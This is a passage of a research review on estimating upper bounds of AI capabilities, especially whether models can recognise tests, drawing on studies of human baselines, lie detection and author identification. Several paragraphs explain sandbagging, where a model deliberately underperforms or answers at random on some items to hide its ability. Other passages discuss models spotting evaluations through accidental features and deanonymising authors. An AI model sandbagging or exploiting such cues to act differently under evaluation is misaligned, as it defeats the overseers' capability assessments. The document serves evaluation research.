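Poor test conditions make a failure much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, but they barely weaken a success as evidence that it has the ability. A leaked answer key would have the opposite effect, because it would let models pass without the ability. The same reasoning applies to a team of experts.

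The second form is "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks real competence if its method differs from the human one. Millière and Rathkopf compare a model that looks up memorised sums with one that has learned a general method of addition. Only the second is competent at addition, even if people add differently, because its method works on new sums. By this standard, the outline network falls short because it failed when the colour of the lines changed, whether or not it worked as people do.

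Their standard is too strict for a developer assessing whether a model can recognise tests. A model that spots an evaluation by an accidental feature of its file names may have no general understanding of evaluations, but it has still recognised that evaluation. To set an upper bound on this ability, the developer has to rule out success through such shortcuts as well as through real competence.

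Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human thought is the only proper standard, because it is the only undisputed case of thinking with language and because models learned from human text. They accept human thought as a starting point. Whether a model has an ability is then a question for experiments, and nobody should define the ability so narrowly that only people could have it.

### Nested sentences

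Their best example of mismatched conditions concerns grammar. In the invented sentence "The keys that the man whom the guards watch holds are rusty", three subjects come before three verbs, and each verb must agree with its own subject. "Are" agrees with "keys", nine words earlier. Such sentences test whether a reader or a model can keep track of structure, because the noun nearest a verb is often not its subject.

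In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues reported that people did better than language models at the harder agreements in sentences of this kind. But the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models were tested zero-shot, with no examples or explanation. In a study that first appeared in 2023, Lampinen gave models a prompt with a few examples, meant to match the people's preparation. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had been tested on.

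These results come from models that developers have since replaced several times, but the lesson about method still holds. Lampinen showed that the earlier gap was not evidence of a limit on what models could do. He did not show that models process nested sentences as people do, and a few examples in a prompt are not the same as a training session. An experimenter could also have matched the conditions by testing people without training, but that would have shown only that both people and models do worse when nobody explains the task.

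The evaluators in the exam experiment were in the same position as Lakretz's models, so their low score is no stronger evidence of a limit on their capability than the models' low score was.

### Demands that hide an ability

Hu and Frank found in 2024 that even the form of a question can hide what a model can do. They tested whether models distinguish correct sentences such as "Every child has studied" from incorrect ones such as "Every child have studied". In one method, they showed the model both sentences and asked which was better. The other method used the probability that a language model assigns to any string of words. They counted the model as right if it assigned the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one.

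Across the models and sentence collections that Hu and Frank tested, comparing the probabilities a model assigned to sentences often gave better results than asking it about their grammar. As the title of their article indicates, the effect concerned smaller models in particular. They explain that answering the question requires a second ability, passing explicit judgment on grammar. Millière and Rathkopf agree, and call such a demand "auxiliary" because it lowers the score and is conceptually separate from the ability the test is meant to measure.

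Experiments that ask people to tell tests from deployments, or lies from truths, require an explicit answer. A participant might behave slightly differently in a staged environment without being able to say that it is staged. If she then answers "deployment", the experimenter records that she failed to tell the difference, even though her behaviour might have distinguished the test from a deployment.

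Researchers can disagree about which demands of a test are auxiliary. In 2023, Webb and colleagues reported that models could match or beat the average person at letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied in 2024 that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which models did unreliably unless they could run code. People also have to count, but they can look back at the printed alphabet. For predicting what a deployed model will do, whether counting is defined as auxiliary matters less than whether the model will still have trouble with it. A model that failed the puzzles only because it couldn't run code may be able to run code once deployed.

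A model can also fail because it does too little computation before answering. Models often do better when a prompt tells them to reason step by step first, and Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2025 that letting a model write more reasoning raised its scores on hard mathematics and science questions. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model that repeats steps of internal computation without writing out its reasoning. One test question described somebody who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps but needed larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to identify what was too big. After a few steps it wrongly preferred "jars", but after more steps it preferred "glow sticks". Only the number of steps had changed, so the early mistake did not show that the model was unable to answer the question.

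A model may score poorly even after it has learned a good method. Nanda and colleagues (2022) studied a small network learning a kind of clock arithmetic. The network formed a general method while memorised answers still interfered with its results on new sums, and those answers disappeared only later.

### Conditions for the human side of an experiment

Experimenters can correct for many of these problems when they test people, but in practice the human data have often been the weaker part of the comparison. Cowley and colleagues describe a claim, based on one person's answers, that a program had surpassed people at classifying images. For some widely used language benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), they could not find out how many people had taken part, how the researchers had recruited them, or how much their scores varied.

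**Sampling.** A small sample can hide a real difference. Kul and Wills found that CoCa outscored people by a similar margin in two experiments with 50-millisecond glimpses. With 25 participants, the data favoured a real difference by only about 3 to 1; with 398, by more than 1,000 to 1. Individual scores in the larger experiment had a standard deviation of 13.5 points around an average of 86%, so the average described many participants poorly. For an upper bound, the best participants matter more than the average one, and an experimenter should test them again on new items to check that they were not just lucky. Cowley and colleagues also advise against using members of the research team as participants, because they have their own ideas about how to do the task.

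**Experts.** Whether to recruit novices, experts or both depends on the claim. An upper bound calls for the most skilled people available, as the gap between fingerprint examiners and novices showed. A job title is a weak guarantee of skill, so the safest course is to select people by their scores on a separate set of items and to report those scores along with their experience. Wei and colleagues, who published a checklist for human baselines in 2025, have criticised reports that place a model "above human average" without saying how expert the people were. (A human baseline is the score that people reach on a test, used as a comparison for a model.)

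Cowley and colleagues recommend giving people and models the same trials or, where that would take too long, trials with similar features. The cropped photographs show that identical items can still be unfair if the experimenter selected them with only one side in mind. Kul and Wills picked their "difficult" categories because older networks did badly on them, without regard to how people did. That selection partly explains why people beat those networks at recognising plates, vases and baskets. Cowley and colleagues also suggest leaving out items so hard that people might give up, which keeps participants engaged. But an experimenter who wants to predict a model's results should be careful about leaving them out, because a model may do well on the items that frustrate people.

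The answer key also needs checking. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks on subjects such as humour, irony and moral judgment. On average, people's answers matched the official ones 69.7% of the time. On one benchmark, which asks whether remarks are supportive, they matched 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of these mismatches are probably errors in the key. The risk of a wrong key is smaller in discrimination tasks if the experimenters kept a reliable record of where each item came from.

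People and models need equivalent explanations of the task and equivalent practice, and a pilot with a few people can show whether they understand it. Cowley and colleagues' own experiment shows how hard this is. People and a program first saw five examples of each of five categories of strange objects, then a single example of a sixth, and had to sort new objects. To keep human memory from determining the result, the experimenters showed people blurred reminders of the categories while they answered.

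| | People, easy trials | People, hard trials | Program, easy trials | Program, hard trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories with five examples | 94.6% | 71.9% | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| Category with one example | 95.8% | 70.4% | 54.4% | 36.7% |

The program appears to be far worse than people at learning from one example, but Cowley and colleagues attribute its drop in performance to poor handling of an imbalance in its memory. It labelled each object by finding the most similar examples in that memory, which held one example of the new category and five of each of the others. The experiment therefore left the program with a handicap after removing one from the people. Cowley and colleagues acknowledge that their framework deals with bias on the human side and that bias for or against the machine needs separate attention.

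**Incentives.** People get tired, lose interest and click through questions. Cowley and colleagues paid about $15 an hour and made a tenth of the trials easy questions or attention checks so that they could exclude careless participants. But a flat wage rewards people for finishing and gives them little reason to puzzle over a hard item. Kul and Wills's participants received course credit for taking part, so some might have done better for money. An experimenter who wants to draw conclusions from failure should pay for correct answers, as the exam experiment did, and ask participants afterwards how hard they tried and what they looked for. In a questionnaire on mental workload, most of Cowley and colleagues' participants reported that the task was demanding but not overwhelming.

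Readers can judge these conditions only if researchers describe them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts in drawing up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Under the standard, developers who use a human baseline should say who the participants were and how they were recruited, give statistics on their performance, explain how the experimenters elicited that performance, and describe any differences from the model's test. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. Developers should also say which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern, and whether they decided in advance the conditions under which they would abandon their conclusions. The standard covers only the quality of the report, so a developer could comply with every item and still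 have run a poor experiment.

### A model that may not try

Effort is a more awkward problem with models than with people. Millière and Rathkopf mention the mirror test, in which an experimenter marks an animal and watches whether it uses a mirror to find and remove the mark. An animal may leave the mark alone because it doesn't recognise itself or because it doesn't mind the mark. A model's low score is similarly ambiguous. McCaslin and colleagues note that it may reflect a limit on the model's ability, a poor attempt to draw that ability out, or safeguards that make the model refuse. The model may also underperform deliberately, which is known as sandbagging.

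Suppose that people score 70% on a discrimination task and a model scores 52%. The model may be worse at the task, or the test may not have elicited its full ability. If the model scores 80%, poor elicitation does not matter, because the model can do at least that well unless it was lucky or had already been exposed to the answers. Direct comparisons can therefore show that a model is better than people much more easily than they can show that it is worse.

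A model that holds back can sometimes be detected because it scores below chance. When there are two classes to tell apart, an observer who is wrong 70 times out of 100 has separated them as well as one who is right 70 times, but has swapped the labels. A model that answers at random can't be detected this way, and neither can one that holds back only some of the time. If a model could get 90% right but answers at random on half of the items, it will score 70%, the same as an honest participant with less skill.

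This undermines the apparent advantage of the human-team proposal, which is that testing people avoids the question of whether the model is trying. People's failure supports an upper bound on the model's capability only if there is evidence that they are at least as capable as the model. If that evidence comes from tests on which the model held back, people will look stronger relative to the model than they are, and the upper bound will be too low.

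## Detecting lies: professionals, lay judges and language models

To check whether people are at least as capable as a model, a researcher needs a task that both have attempted many times. Lie detection has the longest record. Psychologists have tested human judges for decades, and computer scientists have spent about 25 years building programs to detect lies. In a typical experiment, some speakers tell the truth and others lie, perhaps about what they think of a friend. Judges then watch the recordings or read the transcripts and say who lied, but they cannot question the speakers.

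### The record of human judges

In 2006, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

If lies count as the signal, these rates give the judges as a group a d′ of 0.20 and a criterion of 0.18. They could barely tell lies from truths and were somewhat reluctant to call a statement a lie. Given equal numbers of lies and truths, they would accept 57% of statements as truthful.

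Psychologists call this leaning truth bias. According to communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people assume that others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. A common explanation, which Higley (2025) reports in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, is that doubting everyone would take a lot of effort and strain relationships.

Truth bias explains why people misjudge more lies than truths, but it does not explain their low accuracy. Judges with the same d′ and no bias would still be right only 54% of the time, because they would catch more lies but also disbelieve more truths. The bias probably helps in everyday life. If one statement in ten were a lie, judges with the rates Bond and DePaulo found would be right 60% of the time, while unbiased judges with the same d′ would stay at 54%.

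### Professionals and "wizards"

On average, police officers and judges are hardly better than students at detecting lies. Professionals score about 54.5% and lay judges about 53.3%, which for unbiased judges would mean a d′ of 0.23 and 0.17.

Laboratory material may put professionals at a disadvantage, because liars in experiments usually risk very little. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) write in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* that signs of deception are more pronounced in face-to-face encounters where a lie has immediate consequences. A detective might therefore detect lies better in her own interviews than in a psychologist's study. This is hard to check because researchers rarely know for certain who lied in a real interview.

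A few professionals may also be much better than average. In 1991, Paul Ekman and Maureen O'Sullivan reported that US Secret Service agents got about 64% right on a test with ten filmed speakers, while the other groups, including police officers, judges and psychiatrists, did little better than chance. Lucky guessing alone can't explain the agents' score. But they all judged the same ten speakers, and the best of several groups on a single test will usually look better than it is. In 2004, O'Sullivan and Ekman claimed to have found 29 "wizards" of lie detection among the many people they had tested.

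Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal replied in 2007 that chance could explain the wizards' scores. Suppose, for example, that 10,000 people, each with a true accuracy of 54%, take a test of ten items. About 200 of them will get at least nine right. If those 200 take two more tests of the same length, about 34 will get at least eight right on one or both, and so will have at least two excellent scores without any special skill. Fewer than two people would be expected to excel on all three tests, so doing that would be better evidence of skill. Bond and Uysal did not rule out that wizards exist, and they described the sort of evidence that could identify one.

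In 2008, Bond and DePaulo analyzed 247 samples of judges and found that, after correcting for measurement error, people hardly differed in their ability to detect lies. The highest scores were no higher than chance would produce in groups of that size. People differed more in how inclined they were to believe others. Whether a speaker was believed depended mostly on how credible they seemed, whether or not they were lying.

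If skill varies so little, an experimenter who wants an upper bound can learn nearly as much from a team of ordinary people as from a team of detectives, and need not worry much about having missed someone exceptionally good at detecting lies. But the narrow range among people doesn't show how well other kinds of observers, such as language models, can detect lies.

### Language models without labelled examples

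*Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) asked people and zero-shot language models the same question about whether statements were truthful, varying its wording. People were right 50% to 53% of the time, depending on the wording, and judged 59% to 64% of statements truthful. The models judged 67% to 99% truthful. When the question did not mention honesty, GPT-4's answers never raised the possibility of deception.

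The later article *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) reproduces the models' detailed results, pooled over three systems from 2023. The last column adds d′, calculated from the published rates.

| What the prompt told the models | Lies caught | Truths recognised | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether the writer was lying | 1.1% | 99.8% | 51.4% | 0.50 |
| The text might be deceptive | 4.5% | 98.8% | 53.2% | 0.55 |
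| Half of the texts are deceptive | 44.7% | 78.0% | 61.3% | 0.64 |

Accuracy rose by ten points from the first prompt to the last, but d′ changed much less. The models seem to have separated lies from truths about equally well throughout, and the last prompt mainly made them more likely to answer "deceptive". The d′ values in the first two rows are rough because they depend on the very few texts that the models labelled as lies. Still, a person with 53% accuracy and no bias has a d′ of only 0.15, so even these early models may have been more sensitive than the people, although both looked equally poor on accuracy under the first two prompts.

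Barkett and colleagues then tested eight newer models on 200 hotel reviews, half of them written by people paid to invent a stay. These are the results for five of the models when the prompt warned that a review might be deceptive.

| Model | Lies caught | Truths recognised | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 75% | 74% | 74.5% | 1.32 |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 42% | 80% | 61.0% | 0.64 |
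| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | 43% | 74% | 58.5% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 12% | 98% | 55.0% | 0.88 |
| V3 (DeepSeek) | 47% | 54% | 50.5% | 0.03 |

GPT-4.1 is only one percentage point more accurate than Bond and DePaulo's judges, but its d′ is four times theirs. Without its extreme truth bias, it would score about 67%, though this estimate depends heavily on two truthful reviews that the model doubted and could easily be off by several points. A researcher who compared only accuracies would conclude that people and GPT-4.1 were about equally capable and would set the upper bound much too low.

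Barkett and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, have less truth bias than other models. The averages support this, since the reasoning models judged 59% of reviews truthful and the others 71%. But the comparison covers only three pairs of models, and in DeepSeek's pair the reasoning model, R1, judged more reviews truthful than its counterpart under every prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the opposite bias under the prompt in the table, calling only 29% of the reviews truthful. The bias evidently depends on the model and the wording of the prompt, so a figure for "language models" in general would mean little.

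The reviews are also an imperfect test of lie detection. The researchers who collected them took the genuine reviews from travel websites and paid online workers to write the fakes. A model could tell the two apart by differences in how travellers and paid workers write, without detecting any lie. The collection dates from 2011, and Barkett and colleagues think the models had probably seen it in training, although they consider the effect negligible. Their results show that o3 could tell these two sources apart much better than people usually tell lies from truths, but they are weaker evidence that it would outperform people on other kinds of lies.

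Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, found much less skill. In twelve studies, they had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model that Google has since replaced, judge whether people in recordings were lying. It did best on statements about friends, judging 57.7% correctly and calling 71.7% truthful. When speakers answered questions about whether they had cheated, the model called more than three-quarters of them liars.

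In one study, according to Higley, the model recognised 85.8% of the lies and 19.5% of the truths. That gives a d′ of 0.21, almost exactly the human figure, but the model leaned strongly towards answering "lie", while people lean mildly towards "truth". The model's bias greatly lowers its accuracy when most speakers are honest. If one speaker in ten lied, a judge with those rates would be right only 26% of the time. On a set of interviews in which people score over 70%, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9% once the share of liars was realistic.

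The interviews are a counterexample to the argument from human success. People did well on them, and a model that could match people on other recordings did extremely badly. Markowitz and Levine warn only against using "certain" language models to detect lies, which is all their evidence supports. The twelve studies used more than 19,000 simulated judges with different personas, but one model played all of them, so the large number does not make the result more informative about o3 or its successors.

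A few labelled examples can help a model detect lies, but its accuracy also depends on the material. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, gave GPT-4o two to ten labelled examples along with each text. It correctly classified 79.6% of transcripts from court trials, 74.5% of hotel reviews, and 55.7% of statements by people whom experimenters had told to lie or tell the truth about somebody they knew. The last score is about typical for a human, while the first would make the model look excellent, so a researcher's choice of texts can greatly affect how capable the model appears.

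### Trained classifiers and the proposed ceiling

Most automated lie detectors learn from hundreds or thousands of statements labelled as truths or lies. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 289 reports from 25 years and pooled results for 3,653 models on 97 collections of statements. Average accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%) for equal numbers of truths and lies. An unbiased judge with that accuracy has a d′ of 1.31.

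Loconte and colleagues compared this figure with averages from earlier research on other methods. A "cue" here is a feature that is more common in lies than in truths, or the reverse.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without help | 54% |
| Single cues from automatic word counts | 55.2% |
| Amount of checkable detail | 59.7% |
| Several cues scored by hand | 70% |
| Interviews that make lying mentally harder | 71% |
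| Trained models and other automated classifiers | 74.4% |

Three quite different approaches scored between 70% and 75%. Loconte and colleagues think this suggests a limit on how well anyone can detect lies from words, and they doubt that current research practices will raise it.

But an average is weak evidence for a ceiling. Individual models did much better than 74%, including one that Miah and colleagues fine-tuned, which reached 88.1% on hotel reviews. The three averages also come from different statements, so their agreement may be partly a coincidence. Loconte and colleagues searched the literature only up to March 2025. Large language models account for 511 of the pooled results, from 12 reports, and researchers had mostly prompted them without further training. These models were 1.2 points less accurate than simple statistical methods, while smaller, fine-tuned language models were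 3.5 points more accurate. The pooled results are a fair summary of what people had tried by early 2025, but they can't show how accurate a stronger model could be with thorough training.

Part of the ceiling on accuracy may come from wrong labels. Only 12.5% of the reports used statements that somebody could fully verify, such as descriptions of an object or a video. Another 38% relied on participants to lie or tell the truth as instructed, and 26% inferred who was lying from something else, such as a court's verdict or annotators' impressions. If one label in ten were wrong at random, a detector that was right about 80% of the statements would score only 74%.

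Poor labels can raise scores too. Accuracy was 5.7 points higher than for verifiable statements where researchers had relied on instructions for the labels, and 5.2 points lower where they had inferred the labels from a plausible source such as a verdict. For labels from unreliable sources, the analysis gives an accuracy of 12.8%, far worse than guessing. Loconte and colleagues advise caution with that number because nearly all of those labels belong to one type of data, so the analysis cannot separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the data type.

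Only 24% of the models were tested on statements from a different collection than their training data. Testing on a different collection lowered accuracy by 4.7 points in the pooled analysis, and individual studies have found larger drops. Loconte and colleagues cite classifiers that could detect false opinions but fell to chance on false intentions. A model that had learned what lies have in common should not fail so completely on a new subject.

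The trial recordings in Miah and colleagues' study may show the same problem. A network given only the images classified 82% of the trial clips correctly, and 54% of the statements about acquaintances. It may well have learned something about the courtrooms or the cameras, though faces may also reveal lies only in court. There were only 121 trial clips, labelled by the outcome of each case.

Models were 18.5 percentage points more accurate on statements from online experiments than on those from in-person experiments. Loconte and colleagues suggest this is because online studies supply more text to learn from. For in-person experiments, their analysis predicts an accuracy of 62%, with an interval from 45% to 76%. Much of the research on human judges used laboratory recordings, which resemble the in-person experiments more than they resemble online reviews. The fairest estimate of the gap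 between people and trained models may therefore be nearer to 8 points than 20, and the interval is wide enough to include no gap.

### Arguments that differ only in belief

Velutharambath and colleagues doubt that written text carries any general sign of deception. They suspect that many classifiers succeed because of accidents in how researchers collected the data. To test this, they asked people to write a persuasive argument for a given claim, for example that camels store water in their humps, and to say whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer did not believe the claim, whether or not the claim was true. In later versions of the study, the writers stated their belief both before and after writing, in case writing the argument had persuaded them.

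This produced two collections in German and one in English. Velutharambath and colleagues measured dozens of features that earlier studies had linked to lying, such as the use of "I" and the number of negative words. None had a statistically significant relationship with deception in any of the three collections. Some features did in four older English collections, but the relationships were weak and not always in the same direction. For example, a measure of how "authentic" a text sounds was associated with truth in statements of opinion but with lies in accounts of personal plans.

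The classifiers did no better. Guessing scores about 0.5 on the measure used, which combines missed lies with false accusations. Trained models reached 0.7 to 0.8 on one older collection of opinions but stayed close to 0.5 on the new collections. The best results from prompted language models were between 0.53 and 0.57, apart from one prompt that scored higher by making the model call everything deceptive. Larger models, including GPT-4o, did not do much better than small ones.

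With a simple prompt, the language models mostly answered "truthful". Their explanations suggest they did so because they tended to check whether a claim was correct, although they had been told in the prompt that the writer's intention mattered more. One model accepted both an argument that camels store fat in their humps and an argument that they store water. GPT-4o and the others may have been looking for the wrong thing, and a model with a better approach might find a signal. This is less likely because the trained classifiers also failed, and they had learned from labelled examples and had no reason to prefer correct claims.

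The experiment may also have removed real cues along with the accidental ones. Every participant had to argue persuasively for an assigned claim, and the liars differed from the rest only in what they privately believed. A suspect who invents an alibi has to make up events, which may well leave more traces than arguing for a claim one doubts. The results are good evidence that lies do not all share a detectable feature of language, but they do not show whether particular kinds of lie have features of their own.

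### Rewriting statements to change a verdict

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) tested knowledge of what lies look like by having participants rewrite accounts instead of judging them. They trained a classifier on written accounts of personal experiences, some real and some invented, until it was right 78% of the time. They then asked people and Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, to reword an account, keeping its meaning, so that the classifier would change its verdict. Both had up to ten attempts per account and saw the classifier's verdict and confidence after each one.

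After exclusions, the analysis covered 223 accounts reworded by people and 278 by Llama. The table gives the share for which the classifier's verdict changed.

| Aim | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make a truthful account look deceptive | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Make a deceptive account look truthful | 52.7% | 90.6% |

The human success rates are close to 50%, which is above chance here. The experimenters had picked accounts that the classifier had judged correctly with at least 80% confidence, so an aimless rewrite would often leave the verdict unchanged. To measure this, they had Llama paraphrase the accounts once, with no mention of deception. The verdict changed for 35.4% of the deceptive accounts and 0.8% of the truthful ones. People made half of the truthful accounts look deceptive, which almost never happens by accident.

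The comparison also shows that Llama did more than paraphrase. When told to make lies look truthful, it succeeded on its first attempt 53.8% of the time, 18 percentage points more often than the paraphrase written without that aim. Its first attempts to make truthful accounts look like lies never succeeded. Pfründer and colleagues found that people changed their wording in opposite ways depending on the aim, whereas Llama's changes mostly made an account look more truthful whichever aim it was given.

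This one-sidedness limited the damage to the classifier. After Llama's rewriting, its accuracy was 46%, but its AUC had fallen only from 0.86 to 0.77. It labelled nearly everything truthful but still usually gave lies higher deception scores than truths, so a stricter threshold would have restored much of its accuracy. After people's rewriting, its accuracy was 48% and its AUC was 0.59, a loss that no change of threshold could repair.

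A researcher who had tested only the people might have expected a model of similar ability to fail to disguise almost half of the lies, as they did, but Llama failed on fewer than a tenth. She might also have expected it to succeed with at least half of the truthful accounts, as people did, but it succeeded with only one in 24. The human results would have set the upper bound on Llama's ability far too low for lies and the lower bound far too high for truthful accounts, even though the two tasks seem to require the same skill. No overall ranking of people and Llama at "understanding deception" could have predicted both results.

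Pfründer and colleagues conclude that people have a working knowledge of what lies look like, even though they describe it badly when asked, and that the model lacks a representation of deceptive language. The conclusion about people is plausible, but it depends on a single classifier. Pfründer and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have found quirks of that classifier rather than real signs of lying. The participants were also ordinary internet users on a flat hourly wage, and the experimenters dropped the 70 human rewrites that strayed furthest from the original meaning.

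The conclusion about the model is harder to accept. Llama received instructions but no solved examples, and its training to be helpful and honest may have made it less likely to write like a liar, whether or not it could. Its near-total failure shows only what one model did under one prompt, and is weaker evidence than its success with lies.

### Weak cues or weak judges

The low accuracy of human judges could be due to weak cues or to the judges' poor use of them. A language model given the same material could do much better only in the second case.

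Psychologists have mostly attributed people's poor lie detection to weak cues. Pfründer and colleagues cite a 2011 analysis by Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond, who found that people's judgments largely follow cues that are in fact associated with lying. On this view, people use roughly the right cues, but those cues reveal little. Weak cues can be more informative together, however. Loconte and colleagues cite an estimate that a judge who combined several cues effectively could reach about 68% accuracy, which corresponds to a d′ of 0.93. If that is right, even someone who used the cues well would be far from certain, and people also fail to use most of the information the cues contain.

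To separate the explanations, a researcher needs different observers to judge the same material. The statements about acquaintances in Miah and colleagues' study come close to meeting this requirement. A fine-tuned language model classified 67.9% of them correctly from the transcripts alone. Each participant had both lied and told the truth, so recognising a speaker would not have revealed which statements were lies. With 320 statements, a cautious lower bound on the model's accuracy is 63%, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.26 between the lies and the truths. Markowitz and Hancock took some of their material from the same collection, and their human judges scored 50% to 53% overall. The people and the model did not judge exactly the same items, and only the model had labelled examples, but the cues were clearly strong enough to allow accuracy above chance.

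For lies of this kind, poor human performance does not set an upper bound on what a model can do. A developer who assumed that models could not exceed the 54% accuracy of human judges, or the 54.5% of professionals, would have been wrong about trained classifiers by 2025 at the latest. She would have underestimated o3 by about 20 points on hotel reviews, but been about right for Gemini 1.5 Flash on recordings of friends. She could not have predicted from the human results where the limit would hold.

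People's failure to detect lies is more informative when other methods fail on the same items. If people, word counts, trained classifiers and prompted models all score close to chance, the simplest explanation is that the items contain only weak cues to lying. The study of arguments about camels and similar claims comes closest to this, but it did not measure human accuracy. The methods should also differ as much as possible. Language models learn from human writing and, like people, tend to accept what they read as true, so a model that fails alongside people may be repeating their mistake.

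Experimenters can easily add another kind of observer by training a classifier on part of the material, as Golub and colleagues did with exam problems. If the classifier does much better than the human judges, the experimenter should check which features it uses. If it relies on something that will be absent when the model faces the real task, such as differences between text from a travel website and text by a paid writer, its success does not show that the model would succeed at that task.

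## What each side has learned beforehand

A language model and a human expert have learned in very different ways before any test begins. A model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict each word in an enormous amount of text from the words before it. Developers of the leading models don't publish what they train on, but one open collection of training text, Dolma, holds about 2.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.6 billion words in sixty years, roughly a thousandth of what Dolma holds.

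A language model learns to infer who is writing and where without being taught to, because this helps it predict the next words. Griffin and his co-authors, who proposed using a human team, describe models' surprising ability to infer hidden facts about the source of a text from a small sample. They call this ability "Truesight" and say that people don't have it.

An expert has seen far fewer examples than a language model, but she has worked on them and often found out whether she was right. She learns from this feedback which differences matter, but it also keeps her skill narrow. The doctoral students who judged exam problems knew a lot of economics, but economics courses don't teach students to recognise GPT-5's work.

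### Inferring facts about an author

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of what models can infer about a writer. They collected 5,814 comments by 520 users of the discussion site Reddit. Nine models guessed personal facts about each user, such as age, income and place of birth. The clues could be slight. In one example, a writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne because drivers there make hook turns.

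GPT-4's first guess matched the human labels for 85.5% of the facts. Staab and colleagues had labelled the profiles themselves. They could see the names of the subreddits and, in hard cases, use a search engine, while the models had only the comments. GPT-4 got no credit for inferring something the labellers had missed, so the experiment could show that it came close to people, but hardly that it surpassed them. The best hint that it sometimes did is that, from the comments alone, it inferred many of the 51 facts that the labellers could work out only from subreddit names.

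Staab and colleagues emphasised cost, since GPT-4 needed about 1/240 of the labellers' time. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took the same view in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They removed names and links from 338 profiles from Hacker News, a technology forum, and let a model search the web for the people behind them. The model identified 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. Lermen and colleagues argue that a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues, so models don't necessarily exceed human capability and mainly make the work cheaper. If they are right, a patient team of people could substitute for a model.

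Later results are harder to explain by cost alone. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no other samples of the author's writing. One collection held 15,136 reviews written by 3,342 anonymous reviewers for papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had ever been public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. A conference organiser might recognise some colleagues by their interests and style, but it is hard to imagine anyone doing so for thousands of reviews.

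The model's advantage seems to come from how much it has read. Desai and colleagues separately asked Fable 5.2 to rate its familiarity with each reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It identified the author of 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it found the username behind 69% of comments by people with more than 500 contributions to the same subreddit in the past year, but only 2% of comments by people with none. Someone who had worked with a reviewer for years might recognise that reviewer just as well, but a model can draw on this kind of exposure to thousands of writers, which no small team of people could match.

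Average accuracy understates the ability, as it did for the office with the rare misprint. On recently published texts, Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time overall. It reported at least 25% confidence for about a quarter of the texts, and it was right on 87% of those.

A wrong answer can also contain information. The journalist Kelsey Piper described her informal trials in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 identified her as the author from 125 words of an unpublished draft. It failed on a private message by a friend who had published little, but it guessed two people who were close friends of the writer and members of the same chat channel. One commenter suggested that the model named Piper partly because she is known for giving models this test, and her trials are too few to settle that. But a model that can identify a writer's social circle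 may be able to tell one kind of source from another without identifying the exact author.

This matters for evaluation awareness because tests often use simulated users, whose messages a language model writes. Recognising machine-written text therefore gives a model some evidence that it is being tested, but the evidence is imperfect because real deployments contain such text too. The size of the model's advantage over people would depend on its training text. That text may include nothing from a company's internal systems, and Fable 5.2 rarely identified unfamiliar writers. However, the training text may include descriptions of published tests.

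### People who can recognise machine-written text

Human experts do not have a single level of ability either. In 2021, untrained people seemed unable to detect good machine-written text. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) showed participants short stories, news articles and recipes, some written by people and some by a model. Participants were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was its stronger successor, GPT-3.

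The finding that people could tell GPT-3's text from human writing only at chance level is unusually precise. It is based on 1,950 judgments by 390 people, so if the judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 48% to 52%. Brief training with up to three examples raised accuracy to 55% at most. Participants gave contradictory reasons for their answers, and some took good grammar as a sign of a human author because they believed that machines wrote badly.

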